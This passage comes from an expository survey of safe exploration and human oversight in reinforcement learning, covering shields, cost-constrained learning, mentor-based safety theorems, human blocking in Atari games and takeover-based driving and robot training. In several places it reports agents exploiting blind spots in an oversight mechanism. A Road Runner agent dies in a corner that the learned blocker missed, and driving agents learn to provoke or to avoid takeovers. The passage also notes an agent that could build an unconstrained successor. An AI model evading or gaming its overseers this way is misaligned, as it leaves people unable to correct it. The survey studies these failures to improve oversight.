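The number of dangerous proposals, K, matters as much as the miss rate, m. If an agent explores at a fixed rate, K grows without limit, and the chance of no catastrophe falls towards zero for any fixed m, however small. To keep that chance above zero indefinitely, the risks across all steps must add up to a finite number. A risk of 0.01/*t*² at step *t* adds up to about 0.016, which leaves a 98% chance of never having a catastrophe. A risk of 0.01/*t* also shrinks towards zero, but its sum is infinite, so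 a catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1.

### What a clean record can show

Often nobody knows the risk of a catastrophe, and the only evidence is a record of trials without one. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

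By this rule, 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe rule out a risk above about 0.3% per episode. They do not rule out a risk of 0.2%, at which the next 1,000 episodes would have about an 86% chance of including at least one catastrophe. Only dangerous proposals, not harmless steps, provide evidence about the overseer's miss rate, m. To support a claim that m is below one in 1,000, the overseer must catch about 3,000 dangerous proposals without a miss. For a claim that m is below one in 100,000, it must catch about 300,000.

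The rule assumes that every trial carries the same risk. A learning agent breaks this assumption because its policy changes as it learns. A clean record of n episodes still limits the average past risk to about 3/n, but the current policy may be far riskier than that average. Suppose a robot arm practises on soft toys for 950 episodes and then learns to handle knives in the next 50. All 1,000 episodes are clean, but only the last 50 bear on knives, and they support a limit of about 6%. Engineers can make the trials comparable again by freezing the policy and testing it on situations like those it will meet, but the result no longer applies once learning resumes.

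### Shields

A shield is a program that uses a model of the hazards to do the overseer's blocking automatically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) presents it as correct by construction, meaning that its safety follows from how engineers build it rather than from a record of trials without failures.

Engineers first write the safety rule as an automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each event and enters an error state when an event breaks the rule. They also build an abstraction of the environment, a simplified model of what each action might lead to. Together these define a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment determines the outcomes. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the run in safe states whatever the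 environment does. A program can find these states by working backwards. It removes the error states, then repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead out of the remaining states.

For example, suppose a tank must never hold more than 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, there may be no outflow, and once opened the valve stays open for three seconds. The highest safe level is 98 litres with one second left before the valve can close, 96 with two seconds left and 94 with three. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 94 litres. An overseer who judged only whether the next second was safe would let the valve open at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve could close.

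A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of safe actions to pick from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses and overwrites the choice only if it is unsafe. Overwriting again raises the question of whether the agent learns from the proposed action or the executed one.

Both versions depend on the model being accurate. If the pump can in fact deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres can bring the tank to 103. The proof still holds for the modelled tank, but not for the real one. It also doesn't cover hazards that nobody wrote into the rule, such as contaminated water, which a person might notice. A person who misses one overflow in 1,000 will probably catch the next, but a shield with the wrong pump rate will allow the same mistake every time.

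*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates most of this work for small simulated worlds, such as one where the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava and another where it has to avoid an adversary. The software generates a model of the world in a single call, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it, and computes the shield once, before training. This is possible because the simulated world is itself a program. For a real kitchen, someone would have to build and check the model.

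On slippery ground every action may carry some risk, so these shields use probability thresholds. Even if each decision stays within the threshold, the risk over the whole run can exceed it. Suppose a shield allows any action after which a careful agent could keep the total risk of touching lava to 1%. A careless agent can take a new 1% risk at every step, and after 100 such steps the probability that it has touched lava is 63%.

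### Limits on average cost

Constrained Markov decision processes make the weaker promise about expected cost. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent looks for a policy that maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost within a budget d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode. Without discounting, a policy that causes one catastrophe every hundred episodes satisfies the constraint, and it will cause ten on average over 1,000 episodes. Discounting loosens the limit further because later catastrophes count for less. With γ = 0.99, a policy can cause a catastrophe 100 steps into 2.7% of episodes and stay within the budget. Averaging also obscures severity, since a scratch with a cost of 1 in every episode gives the same average as a wrecked robot with a cost of 100 in every hundredth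 episode.

If the budget covers the agent's whole life without discounting, it also limits the probability of a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is never greater than the expected number of catastrophes, so a lifetime budget of 0.01 keeps that chance to 1% or less. But the constraint must then hold while the agent learns, before it knows what is costly. Plaut and colleagues discuss two methods that provably meet safety constraints the agent does not know at the start. Both assume that the agent already has a policy that satisfies the constraints by some margin, that someone resets the agent periodically, and that the agent can observe the safety costs.

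*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves a similar result for an algorithm called SOOPER. Its regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with a better policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The constraint holds throughout. The policy that SOOPER runs depends on the cost so far and the estimated cost of a prior policy, so its safety comes partly from a policy the agent had before it began to learn.

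### Why unlimited exploration courts disaster

An agent without such prior knowledge can again only guess between untried actions. Plaut and colleagues call this dilemma "Heaven or Hell", because one action may lead to a permanently good state and the other to a permanently bad one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that the problem remains even under a very mild standard of success, asymptotic optimality. An agent meets this standard if, in any computable environment, its prospects eventually approach the best available from wherever it has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap can still meet it, as with safe interruptibility.

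They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", meaning a way to get nearly maximal reward forever.

To see why it holds, suppose the agent stops trying some sequence of actions. There is a possible world, identical so far to the real one, in which trying that sequence once more would bring maximal reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must succeed in every computable world, including this one, so it has to keep trying. If each try has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which falls to zero as n grows.

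Cohen and colleagues largely agree with the natural objection that no sensible designer would demand success in every computable world. They consider it reasonable that AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable worlds by their prior probability, may decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. Their own agent, Mentee, hands exploration over to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from it. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

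### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own choices more cautious. Their agent assigns a probability to each possible world and selects the most likely worlds until their combined probability reaches β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those worlds. It asks the mentor to act when every option has a worst-case value of zero, or when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor could do sufficiently better.

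The safety result covers any event that has never happened and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Among the possible worlds is one exactly like the real world, except that this event reduces all later rewards to zero. Nothing in the agent's experience can distinguish that world from the real one. As long as it stays among the worlds the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or defers. If w is the prior probability of that world, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

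(1 − β) / w

With w at one in a million, getting this below 1% requires β above 0.99999999. The mentor only has to avoid causing the catastrophe, not recognise it, and the designers don't have to define it or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over blocking, because a person who would never accidentally cause a complicated failure may still not recognise the actions that lead to it.

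The agent's value approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero, but Cohen and Hutter do not prove how fast either happens. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable except in very simple cases.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) obtains rates with a simpler design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If it assigns probability q to a new event bringing −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor takes over when this value reaches −1, which happens by the time q reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,999, a probability of 0.1% is enough. A randomly chosen mentor also takes over for exploration with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, which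 is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent's own policy is never the first to cause an event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. This guarantee is of the strongest kind if no mentor ever causes the event, even in situations that the agent or another mentor has created.

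But every extra bit in the description doubles the required L. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must exceed 10^30. The theorem's upper bound on the expected number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so at that size the bound exceeds any real agent's lifetime. The agent may need far less help than that, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Ebtekar and Cohen list other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, and the agent avoids harmless novelty as well as dangerous novelty. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

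### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace beliefs about all possible worlds with an assumption they call local generalisation. They assume that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with extra risk of at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two. In their 2024 model, situations arrive one at a time, and each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret here is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

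Plaut and colleagues first prove that local generalisation is not enough to make an agent safe if it asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps. In the worst case, such an agent's regret approaches 1, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. In one version of their construction, the situations fall into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000 and never exceeds 1 in 20,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It guesses on at least 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half of them. The mentor always survives, but the agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

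The prospects improve if the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough for the agent to learn if mistakes were harmless. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations do not cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of behaviour the policies in the class can produce. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy and occasionally asks the mentor so that it can adjust the weights, which makes mistakes rare. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the present situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take.

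For T steps and situations described by n numbers, the regret is then of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the total gap in safety goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows. Ordinary learning guarantees only require the average gap per step to go to zero. An agent could satisfy them while causing 1,000 extra catastrophes in a million steps, 10,000 in a hundred million, and so on.

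In the 2024 model, the agent's performance is judged on whatever situations arrive. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to Markov decision processes in which an action can permanently close off part of the world and nobody resets the agent. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. If the agent enters Hell on its first move and the mentor does not, the agent loses a point on every later step. One mistake can reduce the reward on up to T steps, so the regret can be about T times the regret for catastrophes alone. The average loss per step still goes to zero, because the total risk of a mistake shrinks as T grows.

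Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the agent must ask about 32,000 questions over a million steps when n is 1, about 530,000 when n is 10 and about 930,000 when n is 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is only barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce it. The agent must also measure perfectly how far a situation is from those it knows, and reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs remains an open problem.

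An agent can do without a mentor if it can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* gives abstaining a fixed reward of zero and lets the agent experiment only where it can guarantee that an error will not be catastrophic. The agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can achieve this if every input is far from anything familiar. The method also requires that doing nothing be safe.

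The table sets out the bounds for the agents that use a mentor, leaving out constants and factors that do not depend on T.

| Result | Setting | Performance against the mentor | Mentor's involvement | What the mentor must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, Mentee | Any computable environment | At least equal in the limit, no rate | Probability falls to 0, no rate | Never cause the harm |
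| Cohen and Hutter | Any environment in a countable set that the agent considers | At least equal in the limit, no rate | Probability falls to 0, no rate | Never cause the event |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Any environment that the agent's prior includes | Falls short of the best mentor on at most about T^(2/3+ε) steps, for any ε > 0 | T^(2/3) log T steps, plus a finite number for safety | Never cause the event, for every mentor |
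| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | A sequence of situations, each with a risk of catastrophe | Total regret T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T questions | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Irreversible decision process with no resets | Total regret T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) log T | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class |

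A mentor with a fixed policy gives the same answer to the same question every time, which a tired person may not do. None of these results requires the mentor's policy to be optimal, but a small regret is worthless if the mentor is dangerous, because the agent is then only about as safe as the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

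"Almost always" is a demanding standard when the agent asks often. With n = 1 and a million steps, the 2024 bound allows on the order of 100,000 questions. If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being fatal, the chance that none is fatal is again about 37%. A bad answer that is harmless at first can still do harm later, because the agent will reuse it in every similar situation.

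## Simulated experiments: people who block dangerous actions

Researchers use simulated experiments to try to measure the mentor's reliability, which is an assumption in the theorems. They put a person, or a program that stands in for one, between a learning agent and a video game or driving simulator, and count the catastrophes that this mentor fails to prevent. These failures harm nobody in a simulation, so researchers can let them happen.

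### Pruning actions with a program

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a "protocol program" that passes states and rewards to the agent and actions to the environment. A person can use the program to change any of these. The person doesn't need to know how the agent learns, so the same program works with any learning algorithm.

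One use is action pruning, which prevents the agent from taking particular actions. In a small example, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 1 point, past lava pits worth −200. When it tries to step into the lava, the program blocks the move, leaves the agent where it is and returns a reward of −200 or lower. The agent can't tell whether a person or the environment produced that result. In a grid this small, the program can store every blocked move in a table, and the person can leave once the agent has tried each catastrophic move.

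The person's knowledge can be approximate. Suppose their estimate of each action's value is never wrong by more than 10 points. If the program removes every action whose estimate is more than 20 points below the highest estimate, it never removes the best action, and no remaining action is more than 40 points worse than the best. Abel and colleagues state this as a limit on the agent's total shortfall, but their proof covers only a single choice, and an agent that gives up 40 points at every step can lose far more than 40 in total.

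They tested pruning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, after adding a speed limit for the paddle and a large negative reward for breaking it. During 400,000 actions, an agent without pruning gradually learned to keep its speed down and ended up performing almost as well as the pruned agent, but its total reward over the whole period was about five times worse. A program checked whether each action would break the limit instead of a person, so the experiment measures how much flawless blocking helps a learner.

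### Human blocking in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues used human overseers instead of a program. Two of the researchers, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, watched new agents play three Atari games, slowed down so that they could keep up, and blocked catastrophic actions for about 4.5 hours. The team then paused the game and trained the blocker, a neural network that uses the screen image to score how likely the overseer would be to block a proposed action. The blocker then took over, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

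The blocker stops any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and too many false alarms prevent the agent from learning the game. Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold to avoid misses. They describe starting it very low and raising it until the agent can learn.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Catastrophes with blocking |
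|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Moving up | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | The agent had to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and in Road Runner they died 5,000 times per million frames. Blocking cut that rate by a factor of 50, but the agents still died about 100 times per million frames.

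The researchers chose only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. The overseers therefore had to recognise an imminent catastrophe but didn't have to play the game well.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with. It stopped every catastrophe when tested on a different kind of learner and on an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. One session of human blocking could protect many agents from a hazard that depends only on where the paddle is.

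### Why a penalty was not enough

To find out whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but not blocked from causing one after the human phase ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling toward zero in any of the three games.

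In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as new training changes its weights. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops getting examples of what happens there. In one agent that had mastered the game, the probability of taking a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. When it was high, the agent soon tried the action, received the penalty and learned to avoid it again.

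Random choice of actions was the other possible cause, so the researchers tested it separately from learning, counting how often a protected agent attempted a catastrophe. With both learning and random choice on, the agent did so in 1.2% of episodes. When it kept learning but always took its most probable action, the rate rose to 7.9%. Freezing the network while keeping random choice lowered the rate to 0.3%, and removing both learning and random choice brought it to zero. A blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent is learning, even if it has had almost nothing to block for a long time.

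### How an agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more by dying at the right moment on level 1 and repeating part of it than by moving on to level 2. An early version of the blocker blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker failed to block this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the rate without oversight.

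The agent needed no information about the blocker to exploit its errors. It tried actions at random and repeated those that earned reward, and reward was available where the blocker was wrong. Testing the blocker on held-out examples from the human phase could not have revealed these errors, because the agent had not yet gone to the corner during that phase.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The repair was quick, but they knew it was needed only because the agent had died so often. At 0.002 deaths per frame, an agent dies 2,000 times in a million frames.

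### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend overseeing the agent, C, as

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations the person sees for every catastrophic one, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours of human time. By the rule of three, catching all 120 catastrophic examples would rule out only miss rates above 2.5%.

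As the agent learns to avoid catastrophes, the person has to watch longer to see one. In Pong, ρ rose to about 100,000 after 200,000 frames. If the overseers had started with an agent that already avoided catastrophes this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or about 330 eight-hour shifts.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Space Invaders. After the overseer blocked the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. The overseer would have needed an estimated 70 hours to see it shoot at the other barriers. The researchers avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

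In harder games, most of the human's time goes to waiting for the agent to reach new situations. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge, and algorithms of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a human would have to watch for a year or more. The A3C and DQN agents they used are now about a decade old, so their game scores are outdated, and an agent that reached every room sooner would need less watching. But a faster learner also stops making mistakes sooner, which raises ρ.

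The researchers suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, and calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. The detector that decides when to call would then have to miss as few dangers as the person does.

### Learning from takeovers in simulated driving

A moving car always needs steering, and on a road nobody can end the episode and start again. The driving experiments therefore let the overseer take the wheel, and the agent learns from what the overseer does. Most use MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles.

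*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a method called EGPO. In its main experiments, the overseer, called the expert, is another trained driving policy. It takes over whenever its own probability of choosing the agent's action falls below a threshold. The agent learns from the simulator's reward and from each takeover, which raises the estimated value of the expert's action and lowers that of the agent's. The training objective also limits the expert's control to about 20 steps per episode. Peng and colleagues found that weaker experts let through more collisions during training and produced worse drivers.

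Human-AI copilot optimization, or HACO, uses a human overseer and no reward from the simulator. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train the agent to maximise

E[Q(s, a) + H(π) − Q_int(s, a)]

Q is a substitute for the missing reward. At each takeover, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers that of the agent's. It also passes these values back to earlier states, so that the agent prefers actions leading to situations the person likes. H(π) measures how varied the agent's actions are, which keeps it exploring where the person permits. Q_int is the expected future cost of takeovers, and the cost of a single one is

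C = 1 − cos(a_n, a_h)

where a_n is the agent's action and a_h the person's, each a combination of steering and acceleration. If both point the same way, the cost is 0, and if they are opposite it is 2. The measure ignores strength, so an agent that brakes gently when the person brakes hard pays nothing.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents PVP, a method that gives the person's actions a high value label and the rejected actions a low one. Ordinary value learning then spreads these labels to the states the agent explores alone. The researchers tried PVP with several control devices and in the game Grand Theft Auto V.

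In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the overseer sees a forecast of where the agent's current action will take the car and uses it to decide whether to step in. If the overseer does, the agent learns to prefer the human's action in both the current state and the next few forecast states. Each correction therefore provides several training examples, but this assumes that the same steering would still be right a moment later, which may not be true on a sharp bend.

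### Agents that seek takeovers and agents that avoid them

Li and colleagues removed the takeover cost from HACO to see what it contributed. The agent trained without it drove straight for the edge of the road. During training, heading for the edge had made the person take over, and the person's good driving had raised the agent's estimated values. In tests, with nobody to take over, the agent never reached its destination. EGPO agents trained without a limit on takeovers did the same thing.

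When every takeover carried a flat penalty of 1, HACO failed in the opposite way, and the trained agent stayed at its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to the overseer's reaction time. By the time a person takes over, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a flat penalty then punishes the correction. The cosine formula gives a small penalty if the agent is already doing what the person does.

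These are the two effects that safe interruptibility is meant to prevent, and they appeared after small changes to one learning rule. The theory's remedy is to make the agent learn nothing from interruptions, but this can't be applied to HACO agents, which learn the task from interruptions alone. Li and colleagues ran each of these variants only once, to save human time, but the EGPO result comes from five runs with an automated expert.

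### Violations and human time

In the main experiment, training with HACO took about 50 minutes. The person watched all 30,000 steps and drove for 8,316 of them, and the car had about 30 collisions with vehicles or obstacles. SAC, a standard off-policy method, reached a similar success rate in tests after a million training steps and nearly 2,800 collisions. Two earlier takeover methods, HG-DAgger and IWR, had 38 and 77 collisions in single runs.

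The table compares this with a small human trial of EGPO on a single map and with an experiment by Xue, An and Yan in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*. Xue and colleagues counted driving off the road as well as collisions, and also tested PVP and RLIF, the method that gives a negative reward whenever a person steps in. The rates per 1,000 steps are calculated from the published totals.

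| Experiment | Method | Training steps | Steps that needed a person | Violations | Per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single map, 2021 | EGPO with a human overseer | 15,000 | 15,000 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Single map, 2021 | SAC with a limit on collisions | 185,000 | 0 | 453 | 2.4 |
| Many maps, 2022 | HACO | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 |
| Many maps, 2022 | SAC with a collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,768 | 2.8 |
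| Many maps, 2022 | PPO with a collision penalty | 1,000,000 | 0 | 24,340 | 24.3 |
| Novice overseers | Agent-gated shared autonomy | 20,000 | 7,900 | 51 | 2.6 |
| Novice overseers | PVP | 20,000 | 20,000 | 64 | 3.2 |
| Novice overseers | RLIF | 20,000 | 20,000 | 63 | 3.2 |

Li and colleagues describe HACO's total violations as two orders of magnitude better than the baselines. Against SAC, most of that difference comes from shorter training. HACO trained for one thirty-third as many steps, and its violation rate per step was a little over a third of SAC's. Shorter training gives the agent fewer chances to crash, which is a real benefit, but the figure doesn't mean that the overseer stopped 99% of collisions. SAC's average also includes a long period after the agent had improved, so comparing only the first 30,000 steps would probably favour the overseer more.

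Even with an expert's hands on the steering wheel, there were 30 collisions in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds. Some may have been as minor as clipping a traffic cone, since the count ignores severity. But none of the driving experiments prevented every collision, which is the standard for catastrophes that must not happen even once.

### A bound on the overseer's errors

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps during training, V, in which later steps count for less:

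V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K′ / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the chance per step that the person's own action is unsafe, κ covers unsafe actions that the person lets through, and K′ measures how wide a range of actions the person tolerates. If ε and κ are both 1 in 10,000, K′ is 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is about 0.02, but at this discount the sum mostly reflects the next 100 steps, or about ten seconds of driving. Over all 30,000 steps, the same error rates allow six unsafe steps.

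The proof also has a more serious weakness. It assumes that the agent's chance of choosing an unsafe action that the person would let through is no greater than κ, the size of the set of such actions. That holds for an agent whose actions are well spread out. But an agent that has learned to prefer exactly these unsafe actions, as the Road Runner agent did, can choose them nearly every time, however small the set is. The proof for EGPO has the same weakness.

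### Letting a second agent call the overseer

Xue and colleagues recruited students with little or no experience of MetaDrive and added random delays and changes of speed to imitate remote control. In their method, a second learning agent, the gating agent, monitors the car and calls the person when it predicts that doing so will give a better result than leaving the driving agent in control. After each call, the person says whether it was justified and whether the takeover went better than the previous one, and the gating agent learns from these answers. The driving agent receives a reward of −1 for the action just before a call and 0 for its other actions. It never trains on the person's driving, so it can't learn a novice's steering mistakes.

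The novices had to attend to about 40% of the steps, whereas overseers using PVP or RLIF watched throughout. There were also about a fifth fewer violations during training than with either of those methods. The trained agents still drove poorly, reaching their destination in 40% of tests (compared with 19% for RLIF and 17% for PVP) and committing nearly six violations per episode.

This arrangement shifts the risk of missing a danger from the person to the gating agent, because the person may not be watching if the gating agent fails to call. Xue and colleagues show this failure in an older kind of gate, which calls for help when the agent is uncertain. The gate gave a low probability of calling as a car headed in a dangerous direction. A few visits to a dangerous place can make the agent less uncertain about it, even though the place is no safer.

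### Results from 2026

The driving scores from 2021 and 2022 are now out of date. They came from small networks trained from scratch, whereas *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) starts with a large pre-trained model that processes images and language. It trains the model on experts' takeovers, teaches it to describe the hazard beforehand, and lets it practise in simulated reconstructions of the scenes. The paper reports the best results to date on Bench2Drive, a benchmark for simulated driving.

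*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is closer to HACO. Training penalizes the agent for violations and takeovers and returns more often to the moments that caused concern. The paper claims better safety than earlier human-in-the-loop methods in MetaDrive and in CARLA, another driving simulator, including when the vehicle is under simulated attack.

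Test scores measure only the trained agent, and even its violations can be hard to see in them. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), which trains a CARLA agent on human interventions, multiplies the fraction of the route completed by a violation score, where 1 means no violations. A car that finishes the route with a violation score of 0.6 therefore gets the same result as one that breaks no rules but stops after 60% of the route.

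Two other papers from 2026 found problems in their own MetaDrive tests. MetaDrive chooses a scene by dividing a seed number by the number of scenes and taking the remainder. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports that, with the default of 100 scenes, its test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 selected scenes 0 to 19, which were also in the training set. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports a similar overlap, and also found that a simulator reused across episodes kept some of its state, so one episode could affect the next. Neither paper tested the takeover methods, but when a study reports a high score on supposedly unseen MetaDrive roads, it is worth checking how the researchers separated those roads from the training roads.

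### What the simulators leave out

Researchers can count catastrophes automatically only if a program can recognise them. In Pong, such a program could have checked the paddle's position and blocked dangerous actions itself, as Abel and colleagues' program did by checking the paddle's speed. Experiments with predefined hazards therefore can't measure how well people recognise harms nobody listed in advance. Road Runner comes closest to testing this, because the game registers a death but does not identify the move that leads to it. It is also the only Atari game in which blocking did not prevent all catastrophes.

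The Atari overseers had as much time as they needed. They took an average of 0.8 seconds per observation, during which an Atari game at normal speed shows about 48 frames. HACO ran in real time, and its overseer failed to prevent about 30 collisions.

The choice of overseers also makes the results look better than they are. Saunders and Sastry had helped define the catastrophes they were watching for, and each HACO experiment used one person. Trained policies, which don't get tired, stood in for people in the main EGPO experiments and in Xue and colleagues' tests on simulated walking robots. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects learning methods of this kind for ordinary cars, on the grounds that average drivers can't be expected to intervene as consistently as experts.

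None of the simulated agents could disable the mechanism that blocked its actions. Abel and Saunders both assigned the penalty to the action the agent proposed, the same arrangement that gave the robot in the warehouse example a motive to break its receiver. A Pong agent has no receiver to break, so its good behaviour under blocking is little evidence of how an agent would behave if it could interfere with its overseer.

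Finally, when a dangerous action gets through in simulation, researchers can study it and run the experiment again, as Saunders and colleagues did after the deaths in Road Runner. On a real road, a person may take over too late, and the damage can't be undone. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), which trains a driving model on takeovers from real roads, compensates for late takeovers by shifting the recorded corrections earlier in half-second steps, which can improve the next version of the model.

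## Trials on physical machines: robots and cooling plants

A physical robot that presses too hard can break a memory card, its own gripper or someone's finger. Training is also slow, because each attempt takes real time and someone often has to put the objects back afterwards. Researchers therefore use human oversight mostly to shorten training. They report success rates and hours of practice, but rarely the harm that oversight prevents.

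### Who decides when control changes hands

In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over from the robot and when to hand back control, and the robot learns to imitate the corrections. Mistakes go uncaught if that person isn't paying attention.

ThriftyDAgger lets the robot decide when to call for human help. It trains several copies of the policy and measures novelty by how much their proposed actions differ. It also estimates the chance of finishing the task, and treats a low chance as high risk. The robot calls when either novelty or risk is high. Designers specify how often the robot may call, and the program sets its thresholds to match. If they allow calls on 5% of steps but 10% are dangerous, half of the dangerous steps will pass without a call, even if the program ranks every step's danger correctly. Copies trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, and the novelty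 measure will then miss it.

A learned intervention model determines when a correction is needed and carries it out. Two such models from 2026, UniIntervene and UniIntervene++, extend HIL-SERL, in which a person decides when to correct the agent.

### HIL-SERL step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used HIL-SERL to teach one- and two-armed robots to insert computer parts, assemble a shelf and thread a timing belt onto pulleys, among other tasks. An operator first steered the robot through the task to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took around five minutes. The team then trained a classifier on the camera images to give a reward when the task looked complete and nothing otherwise.

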